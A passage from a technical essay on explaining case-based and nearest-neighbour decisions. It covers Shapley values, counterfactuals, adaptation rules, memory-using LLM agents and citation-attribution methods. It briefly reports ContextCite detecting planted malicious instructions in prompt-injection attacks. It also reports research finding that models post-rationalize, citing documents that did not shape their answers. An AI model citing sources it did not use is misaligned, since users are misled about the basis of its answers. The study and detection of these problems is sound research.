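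Another way is to delete a case, run the program again and see whether the choice changes. The next nearest case takes the deleted one's place. If the clinic deletes A, the weighted vote uses B, C and D and sends the patient home by 0.833 to 0.25. Deleting any other case leaves the patient admitted. Under the majority vote, deleting A changes nothing, but deleting either B or C brings in D, and the patient is admitted by 2 to 1. Which cases the decision depends on therefore varies with the voting rule, even when the same three cases are on the screen.

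Deleting one case at a time can miss the influence of cases that support the same decision. Suppose the case base held a second patient with the same readings as A, and staff had admitted both. If the clinic deleted either patient, the other would remain and the program would still admit the query patient. Neither case would appear to matter, although deleting both would change the decision.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it, deals with this by considering every possible smaller case base. Imagine that the cases join an empty case base one at a time in random order. Each case gets credit for the change it makes when it joins, averaged over all the orders. In symbols, case i receives:

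φᵢ = (1/N) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / B(N − 1, |S|)

N is the number of cases, S runs over every set of cases without i, and v(S) is the result when the program has only the cases in S. B(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) explain in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* that this is the only division with all of the following properties. The credits add up to the whole result, cases that always make the same difference get the same credit, and a case that never makes a difference gets nothing. If there are several results to divide, a case's credits for each can be added.

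For the clinic's weighted vote, let v be the score for admission minus the score for sending home. If the case base is empty, v is 0. The table compares all three measures.

| Case | Share of the vote | Choice after deletion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (admitted) | 54.5% | send home | +0.968 |
| B (sent home) | 27.3% | admit | −0.533 |
| C (sent home) | 18.2% | admit | −0.366 |
| D (admitted) | 0% | admit | +0.218 |
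| E (sent home) | 0% | admit | −0.120 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.167, the margin by which admission won. Cases D and E were not counted in the vote but still receive credit, because they would have been counted if the case base had been smaller.

### Shapley values for a majority vote

The formula calls for a sum over every possible set of cases, and their number doubles with each case that somebody adds. Jia and colleagues found a shortcut for majority votes that is short enough to work by hand. Number the cases from nearest (1) to farthest (N), and let mᵢ be 1 if case i supports the action in question and 0 if it does not. The result to be divided is the number of supporting votes among the nearest k, divided by k. Then:

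φ_N = m_N / max(k, N)

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/k × min(k, i)/i

For the clinic's majority vote of three, which sends the patient home, the calculation starts from the farthest case:

1. Case E supports sending home, so its value is 1/5 = 0.2.
2. Case D does not, so its value is 0.2 − 1/3 × 3/4 = −0.05.
3. Case C does, so its value is −0.05 + 1/3 = 0.283.
4. Case B also does, so its value is the same as C's.
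5. Case A does not, so its value is 0.283 − 1/3 = −0.05.

The total is 0.667, which matches the two votes out of three for sending home. But some individual values look odd. Case E gets 0.2 although it did not vote, and the nearest case gets the same value as case D, which did not vote either.

Part of the problem is that the calculation divides by k even when fewer than k cases are present, as Wang and Jia (2023) point out in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*. A case base that held only patient B would get a score of 1/3 for sending home, although its one case fully supports that action. Wang and Jia instead divide by the number of cases that vote, and they give an empty case base the score of a random guess. With this change, A and D each have a value of −0.275, B and C each have 0.267, and E has 0.183. Case A's value is now more than five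 times as large, although the case base, the query and the decision are the same. Case E's value is still well above zero.

Jia and colleagues meant these methods for dividing a buyer's payment among the people who supply data, not for explaining decisions to doctors. They mention a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted records and receive a share. Their scores measure how much a record helps the program reach an answer already known to be correct. The clinic calculation above used the program's own choice instead of the correct answer, so it shows what supported the choice but not whether the choice was right.

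The shortcut takes time proportional to N log N, little more than sorting the cases by distance, and Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million records. Weighted votes are much harder, because the time Jia and colleagues' exact method takes grows as N to the power of k. With 1,000 cases and k = 7, it needs roughly 10²¹ steps, compared with about 10,000 for the majority vote. They suggest estimating the values from random samples instead. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) returns to the weighted vote, and *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) covers programs that predict a number. The 2026 paper also describes a general principle, that fast exact methods are possible when a program can work out the result for a set of cases in one pass while keeping track of only a few values.

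For a single decision, a case's share of the vote and the effect of deleting it are probably more useful to a doctor than its Shapley value. Both describe the case base the clinic has, while a Shapley value averages over thousands or millions of hypothetical case bases. That average makes more sense for someone paying for records or checking a whole collection for bad ones.

### A weighted vote in gait screening

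CogCBR is a recent system that decides by inverse-distance voting. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CogCBR*, built it to screen people for Parkinson's disease from the way they walk, using insoles that measure the force under each foot. The main case base holds 115 people, 66 with diagnosed Parkinson's disease and 49 without. Software extracts 41 features from each recording, such as walking speed and the regularity of the stride, and CogCBR compares people on the 18 that carry the most information about the diagnosis. A random forest, a model made up of many decision trees, supplies the feature weights. The system then takes the seven nearest people and calculates:

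P(Parkinson's) = Σ 1/(d + ε) over neighbours with Parkinson's ÷ Σ 1/(d + ε) over all seven neighbours

The constant ε is 0.00000001. If P is at least 0.5, the system classifies the person as having Parkinson's. It also calculates a confidence score:

confidence = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The confidence score is 1 when all seven neighbours agree and 0 when the vote splits evenly. The system refers the person to a specialist if the score is below a threshold that the hospital sets. The clinic's weighted vote of three, with 54.5 per cent for admission, would score only 0.006.

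CogCBR classified 80 per cent of people correctly in cross-validation, a test in which the developers repeatedly hold back part of the data. The form of the vote seems to have mattered little. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the weighted vote had an AUC of 0.785 and the majority vote 0.787. The AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Using the weighted distance raised it to 0.861. Liu, Sun and colleagues kept the weighted vote because it gives the continuous probability that the confidence score needs. Despite their similar AUCs, the two votes can disagree about an individual, as the clinic example shows.

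For every prediction, CogCBR displays the seven neighbours with their diagnoses and distances. For each neighbour, it also lists three features and shows whether the new person's values are higher or lower. Liu, Sun and colleagues say that this explanation is faithful by construction. They are right about the neighbours, which determine the vote, but the claim is doubtful for the features. They describe the three features as those that contribute most to the similarity, but the program picks the ones with the largest value of w × |q − c|, where w is the feature's weight and q and c are the two people's values. A large value means that the two people differ on an important feature. In the clinic example, the formula would select the first reading as the main link between the new patient and patient B, although they differ by two points on it and match exactly on the second reading.

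One of the mistakes shows that a faithful explanation can be convincing even when the decision is wrong. Subject 109 was healthy, but six of the seven neighbours had Parkinson's, and the system gave a 0.90 probability of the disease. The person walked at a normal speed of 1.37 metres per second, but the recording showed very irregular strides and no time with both feet on the ground, which suggests a faulty sensor. Liu, Sun and colleagues present this as a success for the confidence score, which was 0.53, because a threshold of 0.6 would have sent the case to a specialist. But at that threshold the system would decide only 16 of the 115 cases itself. At 0.3 it would decide 40 and get three wrong, including this one.

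The confidence score reflects how much the neighbours agree, with nearer ones counting for more, but not how close they are overall. If all seven distances doubled, P would barely change. Subjects 4 and 81 both received the maximum confidence of 1 because their neighbours were unanimous, although the nearest neighbour was at a distance of 0.97 for subject 4 and 0.53 for subject 81. The developers have not yet tested the display with clinicians, and they list automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, among the open problems.

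### Which features settled the outcome

The explanations so far have named cases, but a patient is more likely to ask which of their own readings led to the decision. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that calling k-NN self-interpretable is "overly simplistic", since long case descriptions are hard to read. They study two kinds of explanation that refer to features of the query, for programs that choose between two outcomes by majority vote with an odd k.

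A *sufficient reason* is a set of the query's features whose values guarantee the program's choice, no matter how the other features change. The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but it is useless as an explanation, so the aim is to find a small one. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any feature would break the guarantee, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

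Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with three features that can each be 0 or 1. The case base contains all eight combinations, and k = 1, so the program just looks up the answer. The combinations (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) are positive, and the other five are negative. The features could stand for three medical tests, where 1 is an abnormal result and "positive" means that the hospital admits the patient. The hospital then admits patients whose third test is abnormal along with at least one of the first two.

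The query is (0,0,0), a patient with three normal results, whom the program sends home. Two sets of features are minimal sufficient reasons:

- {3}: if the third test is normal, the patient goes home whatever the other two show.
- {1, 2}: if the first and second tests are both normal, the patient goes home whatever the third shows. Neither test is enough alone, because (0,1,1) and (1,0,1) lead to admission.

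Only {3} is minimum, since it has one feature and {1, 2} has two. Both are true and complete explanations of the same decision, so a program that prints only one chooses for the reader, and may do so by accident. A simple way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and drop them one by one, keeping any whose removal would break the guarantee. If the program tries to drop test 3 first, it ends with {1, 2}. If it starts with test 1, it ends with {3}.

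A *counterfactual explanation* is a version of the query, preferably one changed as little as possible, that leads to a different outcome. For the patient with three normal tests, the smallest change is to make the third test and one other abnormal. The program constructs this changed patient, who need not match anyone in the case base.

In the five-case clinic with k = 1, the program admits the new patient at (5, 5) because case A is the nearest. Neither reading is a sufficient reason by itself. If the first stays at 5, the program sends the patient home once the second rises above 6, where case C becomes the nearest. If the second stays at 5, the same happens once the first rises above 5.75, where case B becomes the nearest. The only sufficient reason is therefore both readings together, which the patient already knows.

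The counterfactual is much more informative. Points equally far from A and B lie on the line 2x + y = 16.5, where x and y are the two readings. The point on this line closest to the query is (5.6, 5.3), which is 0.67 away. A patient just beyond it goes home even though both readings are worse than the query's, much like the earlier patient at (6, 5).

Barceló and colleagues also give an example with images. They took handwritten 4s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and reduced each to black and white pixels. With k = 1, the program correctly classified one test image as a 4. The closest counterfactual, which the program classified as a 9, differed from it in 13 of the 784 pixels. Those pixels correspond to a visible difference in the shape of the digits, so a person can easily see what kept the image from counting as a 9. Counterfactuals may be less helpful for other data,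 because the definition allows any combination of values. The nearest counterfactual for a patient might be someone ten years younger or a set of readings that no living person could have.

### How hard these explanations are to find

A program can calculate a k-NN decision quickly, but explaining it in terms of features may take far longer, depending on the distance measure and k. Barceló and colleagues compare Euclidean distance with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on all features, and Hamming distance, which counts the yes-or-no features on which two records differ. In the table, "tractable" means that they give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the data when k is fixed.

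| Task | Euclidean | Manhattan | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a closest counterfactual, any odd k | tractable | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason, k = 1 | tractable | tractable | tractable |
| Check a sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | tractable | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason, k = 1 | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | NP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

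Strictly, the labels apply to yes-or-no versions of the tasks, such as whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is tractable whenever checking one is tractable, because the program can drop features one at a time and check each time whether the remaining ones are still sufficient.

Every label except "tractable" means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every case base, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the worst case, a few extra features can multiply the running time. A task labelled Σ₂ᵖ-complete would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. An algorithm may still be fast on a particular hospital's data.

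Euclidean distance is easier because its boundaries are straight, like the line between A and B in the clinic. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, so the region where the program makes a given choice consists of pieces with flat sides. A standard optimisation method can find the nearest point in each piece. But the number of pieces grows rapidly with k, so calling the problem "tractable" is fair for k = 3 but optimistic for k = 25. Barceló and colleagues give strong evidence that no algorithm for counterfactuals can fully avoid this difficulty.

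Under Manhattan distance, finding a counterfactual can amount to solving a knapsack problem. Each feature change moves a value by some amount and brings the query closer to the opposing case relative to the supporting one. The program has to choose a set of changes that together bring the query close enough to the opposing case, relative to the supporting one, while keeping the total movement within a limit. This is hard even when the case base contains only two cases, one for each outcome.

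Checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is relatively simple when k = 1. The program keeps the features in the reason, copies all the others from an opposing case and checks whether the outcome changes. It repeats this for every opposing case, and if the outcome never changes, the reason is sufficient. This method fails when k ≥ 3 because at least two opposing cases must be close to the query at once, and changing the query to bring it closer to one may move it farther from another.

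The hard problems were often manageable in practice. Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers on a 2020 MacBook Pro, with MNIST images and random data. In their introduction, they report finding explanations in under two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of cases, though their results section mentions only up to a thousand cases. SupportPrim PT is much smaller, with 105 patients and 29 features. But all these experiments used k = 1, and the theory covers only majority votes. CogCBR takes a weighted vote of seven retrieved cases, so neither the running times nor the table shows how long it would take to find such explanations for its decisions.

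## How an old case is adapted to a new situation

A vote can only produce an action that somebody has already taken. That is enough for deciding whether to admit a patient, but a treatment plan has many parts, and a plan that suited one patient often needs changes to suit another.

### Adaptation by explicit rules

Kasimir is a CBR system that suggests treatments for breast cancer. Each problem describes a patient, and each solution is a set of treatment decisions. Doctors in this field work from a protocol, a standard set of recommendations for typical patients, and depart from it when, for example, a recommended treatment would endanger a particular patient. Lieber, d'Aquin and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Adaptation Knowledge for Breast Cancer Treatment Decision Support*, use "similarity paths" to represent how an old problem matches a new one. *Adaptation Knowledge Acquisition*, another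 study of Kasimir, shows how intermediate problems between the old patient and the new one can split a complicated adaptation into simple steps.

The clinic can illustrate the idea if its records also include the length of each stay. Suppose patient A, who was under seventy, stayed for two days, and the new patient at (5, 5) is seventy-five. The clinic has a rule that adds a day for each extra point on the second reading, and another that doubles the stay of anyone over seventy. The program could then explain its recommendation as follows:

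1. Patient A, with readings (5, 4), stayed for two days.
2. A patient under seventy with readings (5, 5) would stay for three days, because the second reading is one point higher.
3. The new patient is over seventy, so the stay doubles to six days.

The patient in step 2 is an intermediate problem and never existed. Listing the steps lets a doctor accept the extra day but object to the doubling. The order of the steps also matters, because doubling before adding a day gives five days instead of six. The explanation faithfully describes the whole calculation, but the rules now provide most of the justification. Even if patient A recovered well after two days, that is weak evidence that someone else needs six.

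Kasimir gives the doctor several suggestions, each adapted from an earlier case, with a justification for the adaptation. Its developers took some of the adaptation knowledge from experts and some from the records. In *Case Base Mining for Adaptation Knowledge Acquisition*, d'Aquin, Badra and colleagues describe CabamakA, a program that searches for adaptation knowledge in the variations between stored cases. They report a successful test on breast cancer treatment.

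Rules learned in this way can also reproduce odd decisions in the records. The clinic's patients A and C have the same first reading, and C's second reading is four points higher, yet staff admitted A and sent C home. A program that compared only these two would learn that a higher second reading is a reason to send someone home. Comparing many pairs reduces the influence of one strange decision, but the program would still learn a bad habit that all the staff share.

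*Modeling adaptation of breast cancer treatment decision protocols in the Kasimir project* lists the complexity of the adaptations and missing information about patients among the difficulties. If a doctor changed a treatment for a reason that nobody wrote down, a rule drawn from the records cannot capture that reason.

### Adaptation by a language model

Language-model agents usually have no such rules. The model reads the retrieved records and writes the next action. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which developers more often use to answer questions from documents.

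*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind for research questions that require web searches and other tools. One language model, the planner, breaks the question into subtasks, and another, the executor, carries them out. Each case consists of a task, the plan for it and whether the attempt succeeded. The retrieved cases go into the planner's input. Neither model's parameters change, so all the learning takes place in the case base and the retrieval method.

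Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour with a formula for the probability of taking action a in situation s with case base M:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c), summed over all cases c in M

Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p is the probability that the language model chooses action a when its input contains the situation and that case. Suppose the clinic used such an agent, and it retrieved case A with probability 0.7 and case B with probability 0.3. If the model recommended admission 90 per cent of the time with A and 40 per cent with B, the overall probability of recommending admission would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

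A developer can inspect μ by printing the retrieval score of every case. Anyone who can run the model can also estimate p by giving it the same case many times and counting the results. But this only measures what the model does with a case. There is no adaptation rule to read, so a doctor cannot object to a particular step as they could with the length of stay. The overall probability also doesn't show whether the cases matter, because a model that recommended admission 75 per cent of the time whichever case it received would produce the same total.

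The formula is also a simplified description of the working system, which puts the K highest-ranked cases into a single input. The model's response depends on all of them together, so the cases don't have separate terms as they would in a weighted vote.

### Retrieval by usefulness

Memento has two versions of retrieval. One ranks cases by how similar their task descriptions are to the new one, using embeddings. The other trains a small neural network to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if the planner receives case c. After a task, training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty

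−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

where r is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The penalty is large when the network was confident and wrong. With this version, a case can rank highly because attempts went well after the planner received it, even if other stored tasks look more like the new one. A user who expects the top case to be the most similar one would misread the list.

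A case can have a high Q without having caused the success. An agent will succeed at an easy task with almost any case in its input, and the penalty does not account for what would have happened without one. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a method that estimates each candidate memory's effect by testing whether it improves the answer, and rejects memories with harmful or unstable effects.

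### How much the cases helped

Zhou and colleagues tested Memento with and without its cases on three sets of questions. The scores below are for partial match, in which another language model judges how closely an answer matches the meaning of the correct one.

| Questions | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher (seven sets of general questions) | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 89.7 | 95.0 |
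| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist academic questions) | 17.4 | 24.4 |

They also tested the agent on out-of-distribution tasks, which differ from those it learned from. They filled the case base with attempts at four of the DeepResearcher sets and used the other three for testing, giving the planner four cases each time. The cases raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The questions in the test sets differed in style but were still general and had short answers, so this is a fairly mild change of task.

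In a separate experiment on DeepResearcher, they varied the number of cases the planner received.

| Cases retrieved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial match | 72.2 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

Giving the planner a single case raised its score by 5.7 points, and the best result, with four cases, was only 0.6 points higher. Zhou and colleagues conclude that CBR works best with a small, high-quality memory. But the table shows the effect of changing the number of cases the planner received, not the size or quality of the case base.

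The evidence that the agent keeps learning from its cases is weaker. Over five rounds on DeepResearcher, accuracy with learned retrieval rose from 80.46 to 85.44 per cent. Without any cases, it rose slightly more, from 78.65 to 84.47 per cent, so the cases do not explain the improvement from round to round. In each round, learned retrieval was 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points more accurate than similarity-based retrieval.

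GAIA is a set of questions that need long sequences of tool use. Memento answered 87.88 per cent of the validation questions correctly within three attempts. It stored each attempt, so a later attempt could draw on an earlier one at the same question. The same pair of models scored 70.91 per cent in a comparison that allowed only one attempt. Memento scored 79.40 per cent on GAIA's test questions, where it could draw only on cases from the validation questions.

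Cases clearly helped overall, but comparing results with and without them doesn't show how. The planner might follow the plan in the retrieved case, or it might only need an example of a good plan. If it only needs an example, an unrelated case might work nearly as well.

### Testing whether the agent used the case

A researcher can separate these possibilities by changing only the retrieved case and checking whether the agent's action changes. Suppose the clinic's agent receives case A and recommends admission. The researcher can remove the case, replace it with an unrelated patient's case, or alter it to show that patient A was sent home. If the agent still recommends admission after each of these changes, it probably did not need case A. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the researcher should first run the agent several times with the original case.

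In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tests like these on four agent systems and nine sets of tasks. They distinguished raw experience, a step-by-step record of a past attempt, from condensed experience, a general lesson that a language model has written from such records. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also damaged the wording of the lessons or replaced the lessons with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols.

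The agents usually depended on raw records. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent must find, clean or heat objects, the G-Memory system completed 78.4 per cent of tasks with one large open model. This fell to 47.8 per cent when Zhao and colleagues replaced its reference records with irrelevant ones. With GPT-5.2 as the model, shuffling the steps in records the system had collected itself reduced success from 75.4 to 47.0 per cent. This suggests the agents used the order of the steps as well as the words in them.

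Changing the lessons mattered much less. Replacing G-Memory's lessons with meaningless symbols left success in ALFWorld at 77.6 per cent. ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, did worse on web tasks when Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, but its success rate hardly changed when they replaced them with irrelevant text or symbols. A removal test alone would have suggested that the agent was using its lessons. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it benefited from superficial features, such as having a block of text where the lessons would normally be.

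They mostly report success rates, though, and these can barely change even when lessons have large effects on individual decisions, because an agent can complete a task by several routes or gain on some tasks what it loses on others. Some lessons clearly changed what an agent did. In one task, a user asked how much money to expect back from a cancelled order. The agent had a stored lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible. Following it, the agent reported a refund of $2,126.32, which Zhao and colleagues list as a failure. Without the lessons, it opened the details of a different order and reported $365.42, which they list as a success.

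The kind of task also matters. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, an agent called ExpeL answered 48 of 100 questions correctly with its normal records and 47 with irrelevant ones. Zhao and colleagues think the model already knew enough to answer without the records. MuSiQue is also one of the out-of-distribution sets on which Memento improved.

The two agents use different models, tools and scoring, so this does not mean that Memento's gain came from something other than the content of its cases. Memento's cases also fall between raw records and lessons, since they contain a specific plan but not every step of the attempt. Replacing its retrieved cases with unrelated ones would directly test whether their content matters.

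### Citations that support an answer without producing it

A simpler approach is to have the model cite what it used. Many RAG systems do this, and an agent could name a past episode as the reason for its plan. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, explain why such citations can mislead. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the document causally influenced the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one.

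Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and tested for it in Command R+, a model designed for RAG. They collected answers with citations, then added short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other documents, where they appeared without any relevant fact. When they ran the model again, it repeated the original phrase in 63 to 70 per cent of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if the document was random, 57 per cent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent if the model had originally cited it for something else.

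The model cited a document containing a planted phrase in up to 57 per cent of cases. The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in citations, but the figure does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The planted phrase may also have influenced the answer, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to examine the model's internal states to check. Still, the experiment shows that a matching phrase is often enough to attract a citation. If an agent names an episode as its reason, that does not prove the episode affected the plan.

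### How ContextCite estimates influence

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate influence by experiment instead of asking the model. Their method works on a response that the model has already written:

1. Divide the retrieved text into sources. These are usually sentences, but they could be whole cases.
2. Make 32 altered copies of the input. In each copy, keep or remove every source at random with equal probability.
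3. For each copy, calculate the probability p that the model would write the original response.
4. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value instead of only those between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted values from which sources are present. A technique called LASSO sets most of the weights to zero, and each source's weight becomes its score.

Suppose the clinic's agent receives cases A and B and recommends admission. The probability of this recommendation is 0.5 with neither case, 0.95 with A alone, 0.27 with B alone and 0.88 with both. In log-odds, these are about 0, 3, −1 and 2. Case A adds 3 and case B subtracts 1 whether or not the other is present, so ContextCite would give them scores of roughly 3 and −1.

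In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 copies were enough for an input of 98 sentences, because only two mattered much. In their main tests, ContextCite identified influential sentences as well as or better than several alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time and choosing the sentences most similar to the response. When malicious instructions were planted in the input, ContextCite gave them the highest score in more than 95 per cent of attacks.

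### Where the estimates fail

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to have trouble when many sources contain the same information. Suppose the clinic's agent receives five nearly identical patients, all admitted, and any one of them is enough to raise the converted value from 0 to 3. As with duplicate cases in a vote, removing one patient changes nothing. ContextCite does a little better because it sometimes removes all five, but only in one copy out of 32 on average. An ordinary linear fit would then give each patient a score of about 0.19. These scores add up to 0.94, although removing all five patients would lower the value by 3. LASSO might even reduce such small scores to zero. This is a serious problem for case-based agents, because retrieval by similarity tends to return cases that resemble one another.

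Several papers report the same difficulty in practice. *CUE-R* (2026) found that removing two supporting passages together did far more harm than removing either alone. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested questions about long documents that state a fact in more than one place. In 40 to 55 per cent of the correct answers, hiding one copy made no difference, but hiding every copy made the model answer wrongly. That result comes from only 81 inputs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) recommends Shapley values because of this difficulty.

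ContextCite did much worse in a harder test. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well such methods identify where a claim came from, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507, with a plausible range from 0.413 to 0.605. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. This result and the earlier success can both be true, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how well the scores predict the effect of removing text, not how well they identify a claim's source. A model can take a claim from one passage and still produce it without that passage, using other passages or its training.

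Other failures arise even when nothing is repeated. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so ContextCite may find no source for it. Similarly, Memento gives retrieved cases to its planner, and its executor works from the resulting subtasks. A case could shape a web search through the plan, but removing text from the executor's input would not reveal this. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to the wrong person.

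The amount of computation needed also limits this analysis, because 32 altered copies take about 32 times as much computation as writing the response. Memento used about 121,000 input tokens (words or pieces of words) on each of the hardest GAIA tasks, so analysing every step of one such task would take nearly four million input tokens.

### What a user can verify

Leake argued in 1996 that actual prior cases give compelling support to a system's conclusions, but this applies only partly to these agents. A user can verify that a retrieved episode exists and read what happened in it, but may be less able to rely on its recorded outcome, because systems such as ReasoningBank use a language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

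In Memento, Zhou and colleagues always take the cases with the highest Q instead of drawing cases at random, partly to make the agent's decision process more interpretable. This makes retrieval repeatable, so an auditor with the same case base and network can confirm which cases the planner received. It does not make the plan any easier to trace to those cases. The stored episode is good evidence of what happened last time, but its influence on the new plan has to be tested separately.

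For an important decision, the agent could run the planner again with unrelated cases and show the user both plans. Replacing all the retrieved cases at once would prevent near-duplicates from hiding a case's influence, but if the plan changed, the user would learn only that the cases mattered together, not which one to examine.

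## Which cases are shown as the explanation

A program can use one set of cases to make a decision and show another to explain it. Developers sometimes do this deliberately, because the cases that produced a decision aren't always the ones that best justify it or show where it would change.

### From the nearest case to the most convincing one

The simplest rule is to show the nearest case whose action matches the program's choice. When k = 1, this explanation is completely faithful, but it can be a weak argument. Suppose a patient at the clinic has readings of (9, 4). The nearest case is D, at a distance of 1, so the program admits the patient and shows D. But D's readings were (9, 5), and a doctor could object that D was sicker.

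Case A would be a more persuasive justification than D. Staff admitted A with readings of only (5, 4), so they have even more reason to admit someone with the same second reading and a much higher first one. This is an *a fortiori* argument, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". It uses a past case that led to the same action on facts that favoured the action no more strongly than the query's do. However, showing A instead of D would give up faithfulness, because A played no part in this decision. The program would still admit the patient if the clinic deleted A.

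Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, designed a way to find such cases. Their program makes its prediction first, then ranks the cases that share it by a separate score:

utility(X, Q) = Σ wₐ × expₐ(X, Q) / Σ wₐ, summed over all features a

X is the stored case, Q is the query and wₐ is the weight of feature a. The function expₐ measures how much X's value for that feature helps defend the prediction. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, illustrate it with a program that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. If the prediction is "over", a stored case of someone who drank less than the user and was still over the limit gets a high score, though a lower one if that person drank far less. A case of someone who drank more gets a low score. If the prediction is "under", cases of people who drank more get the higher scores.

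In eight of nine comparisons, an expert preferred the case chosen this way to the nearest one. But an expert has to draw a curve for each combination of feature and possible prediction, so a system with 29 features and two possible predictions could need 58 curves.

KLEOR avoids this work by using the program's existing similarity measure. The simplest version has two steps:

1. Find the nearest case with a different action from the one the program chose.
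2. Among the cases with the chosen action, show the one most similar to the case from step 1.

The decision should change somewhere between the query and the nearest case with a different action, so the case shown as the explanation should lie close to that boundary. At the clinic, with k = 1, the program admits the patient at (5, 5), and the nearest case with a different action is B. The admitted patient most similar to B is D, which is 2 away from B, while A is 2.24 away. The screen would therefore show D, even though D was much sicker than the new patient. A stricter version of KLEOR also requires the chosen case to be closer to the query than B is, and it would show A.

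KLEOR also assumes that the evidence for a decision gets weaker towards the nearest case with a different action. Here the evidence for admission gets stronger towards B, because B was sicker than the new patient but went home. An admitted patient between them, at (6, 5) for example, would satisfy KLEOR but would be a poor reason to admit the new patient, who is less ill. The curves Doyle and colleagues use avoid this mistake because an expert decides which direction counts as more severe.

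Cummins and Bridge compared this method with three versions of KLEOR on records of 127 people who took a breath test in Dublin pubs. All four methods chose the same case for only 4 per cent of the 4,200 predictions. The predictions themselves were the same under every method, so the case a user saw depended heavily on the selection rule.

Cummins and Bridge state that their aim is justification, but the same rule will also find a convincing case for a wrong prediction. When they asked people to compare the explanations, they used only correct predictions.

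### Showing a case with a different action

A program can show the nearest case with a different action, which CBR researchers call the nearest unlike neighbour, instead of using it to find a supporting case. When the weighted vote of three admits the patient at (5, 5), the nearest unlike neighbour is case B. A doctor who sees both A and B learns that staff sent a sicker patient home, which A alone would not show.

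An unlike neighbour records what staff decided in a past case, but users can easily misread it as a prediction of what the program would do. Under the majority vote of three, the program sends the same patient home, and the nearest unlike neighbour is A, a patient whom staff admitted. However, the program would send home a new patient with A's readings of (5, 4), because the three nearest cases to that point are still A, B and C.

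Some systems show an opposing case only when confidence is low. Gates and Leake describe one by Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle that displays a supporting case, a description of how it differs from the query, and a confidence value. If confidence falls below a threshold, the system adds a counter-case and explains how the feature values in both cases affect the classification. At the clinic, admission gets 54.5 per cent of the three cases' weighted vote, so a confidence threshold of 60 per cent would bring up a counter-case such as B. With k = 1, one case has the whole vote, so a threshold based on vote shares would never bring up a counter-case. The rule could also miss a high-confidence mistake, such as CogCBR's 90 per cent probability of Parkinson's disease for a healthy person.

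Even a supporting case may contain evidence against the decision. David McSherry raised this objection, which Nugent and Cunningham (2005) discuss in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*. Suppose the clinic's program sends a patient home and shows B, whom staff sent home despite a first reading of 7. That reading is a reason for admission, but a reader might take it as a reason to go home. McSherry's system ProCon therefore shows the user which features support the prediction and which oppose it. It learns each feature's effect from the whole case base, so it can be wrong where that effect depends on other features.

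### Stored pairs as counterfactuals

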